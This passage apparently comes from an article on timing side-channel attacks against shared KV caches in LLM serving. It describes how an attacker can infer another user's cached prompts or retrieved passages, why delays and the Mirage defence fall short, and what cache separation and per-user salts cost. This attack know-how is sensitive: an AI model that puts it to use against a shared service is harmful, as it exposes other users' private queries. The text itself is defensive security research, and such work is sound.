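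In a more realistic case, a victim asked questions of a system that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering. In 85 to 97 per cent of cases, an attacker who knew when the victim asked could tell which of four passages the system had ranked first. Sun and Xiao ran all these experiments on their own machines, not on a commercial service. The method only tests for texts the attacker already has.

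Random delays work as poorly here as fuzzy time did on the VAX. Sun and Xiao had to delay every reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to bring the score down to 0.1 on an otherwise idle engine. These delays were 9 to 16 times the time saving they were trying to hide.

They also proved that no way of disguising the shared cache's effects can prevent all leakage and still let one user benefit from another's cached text. Any benefit that B gets from A's cached text has to reach B through something B can observe, such as a faster reply. If B's observations are the same whether or not A sent the text, B gains nothing from it. When the provider tolerates a small leak ε, B's gain from text that k other accounts sent is at most proportional to kε. With no leak, only the provider can benefit, from GPU time that the cache leaves idle.

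This counts against the claim in *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) that its defence is provable. Mirage watches for users who try many different continuations of a sensitive opening, then delays their replies while the GPU carries on with other work. It reduced three published attacks to little better than guessing. But those attacks need many guesses, and Mirage deliberately does not delay the first few. It also lets the saved time pass to the rest of the queue, where one attempt can be enough for an attacker. Nobody has yet reported testing Mirage against the newer attack, but I expect the defence to fail.

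### What separate caches cost

Yan and Zhang found that keeping caches separate raised the median time to the first token by about 45 per cent on a model with 14 billion parameters at moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models as the load increased. Gu and colleagues had expected most of the benefit of caching to remain, because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical openings. The loss depends on the traffic. A long conversation can still reuse its own earlier turns, but an application that puts the same instructions or public document before every user's question loses much of the benefit.

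Selective sharing is meant to keep the savings for text of that kind. Sun and Xiao describe the system proposed in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) as keeping new text private until a detector classifies it as harmless. The method in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) can share a common template and apply the salt starting where the user's own text begins. Mirage serves every prompt from the shared cache, even while delaying replies, and Yan and Zhang report up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches.

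Sun and Xiao prove that such schemes speed up replies only for text whose presence they may reveal. This is harmless for a template that everyone uses, but less so for a public document, because the fact that somebody is reading about a particular illness or lawsuit may be secret.

Sun and Xiao report that commercial services now generally limit a cache to one organisation, workspace or account. This protects strangers who have their own accounts, but many people reach a model through a reseller or an application that sends everyone's requests under a single account, so the provider cannot tell them apart. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that whoever can identify the users pass a separate salt for each one to the engine. vLLM already accepts a salt with every request.
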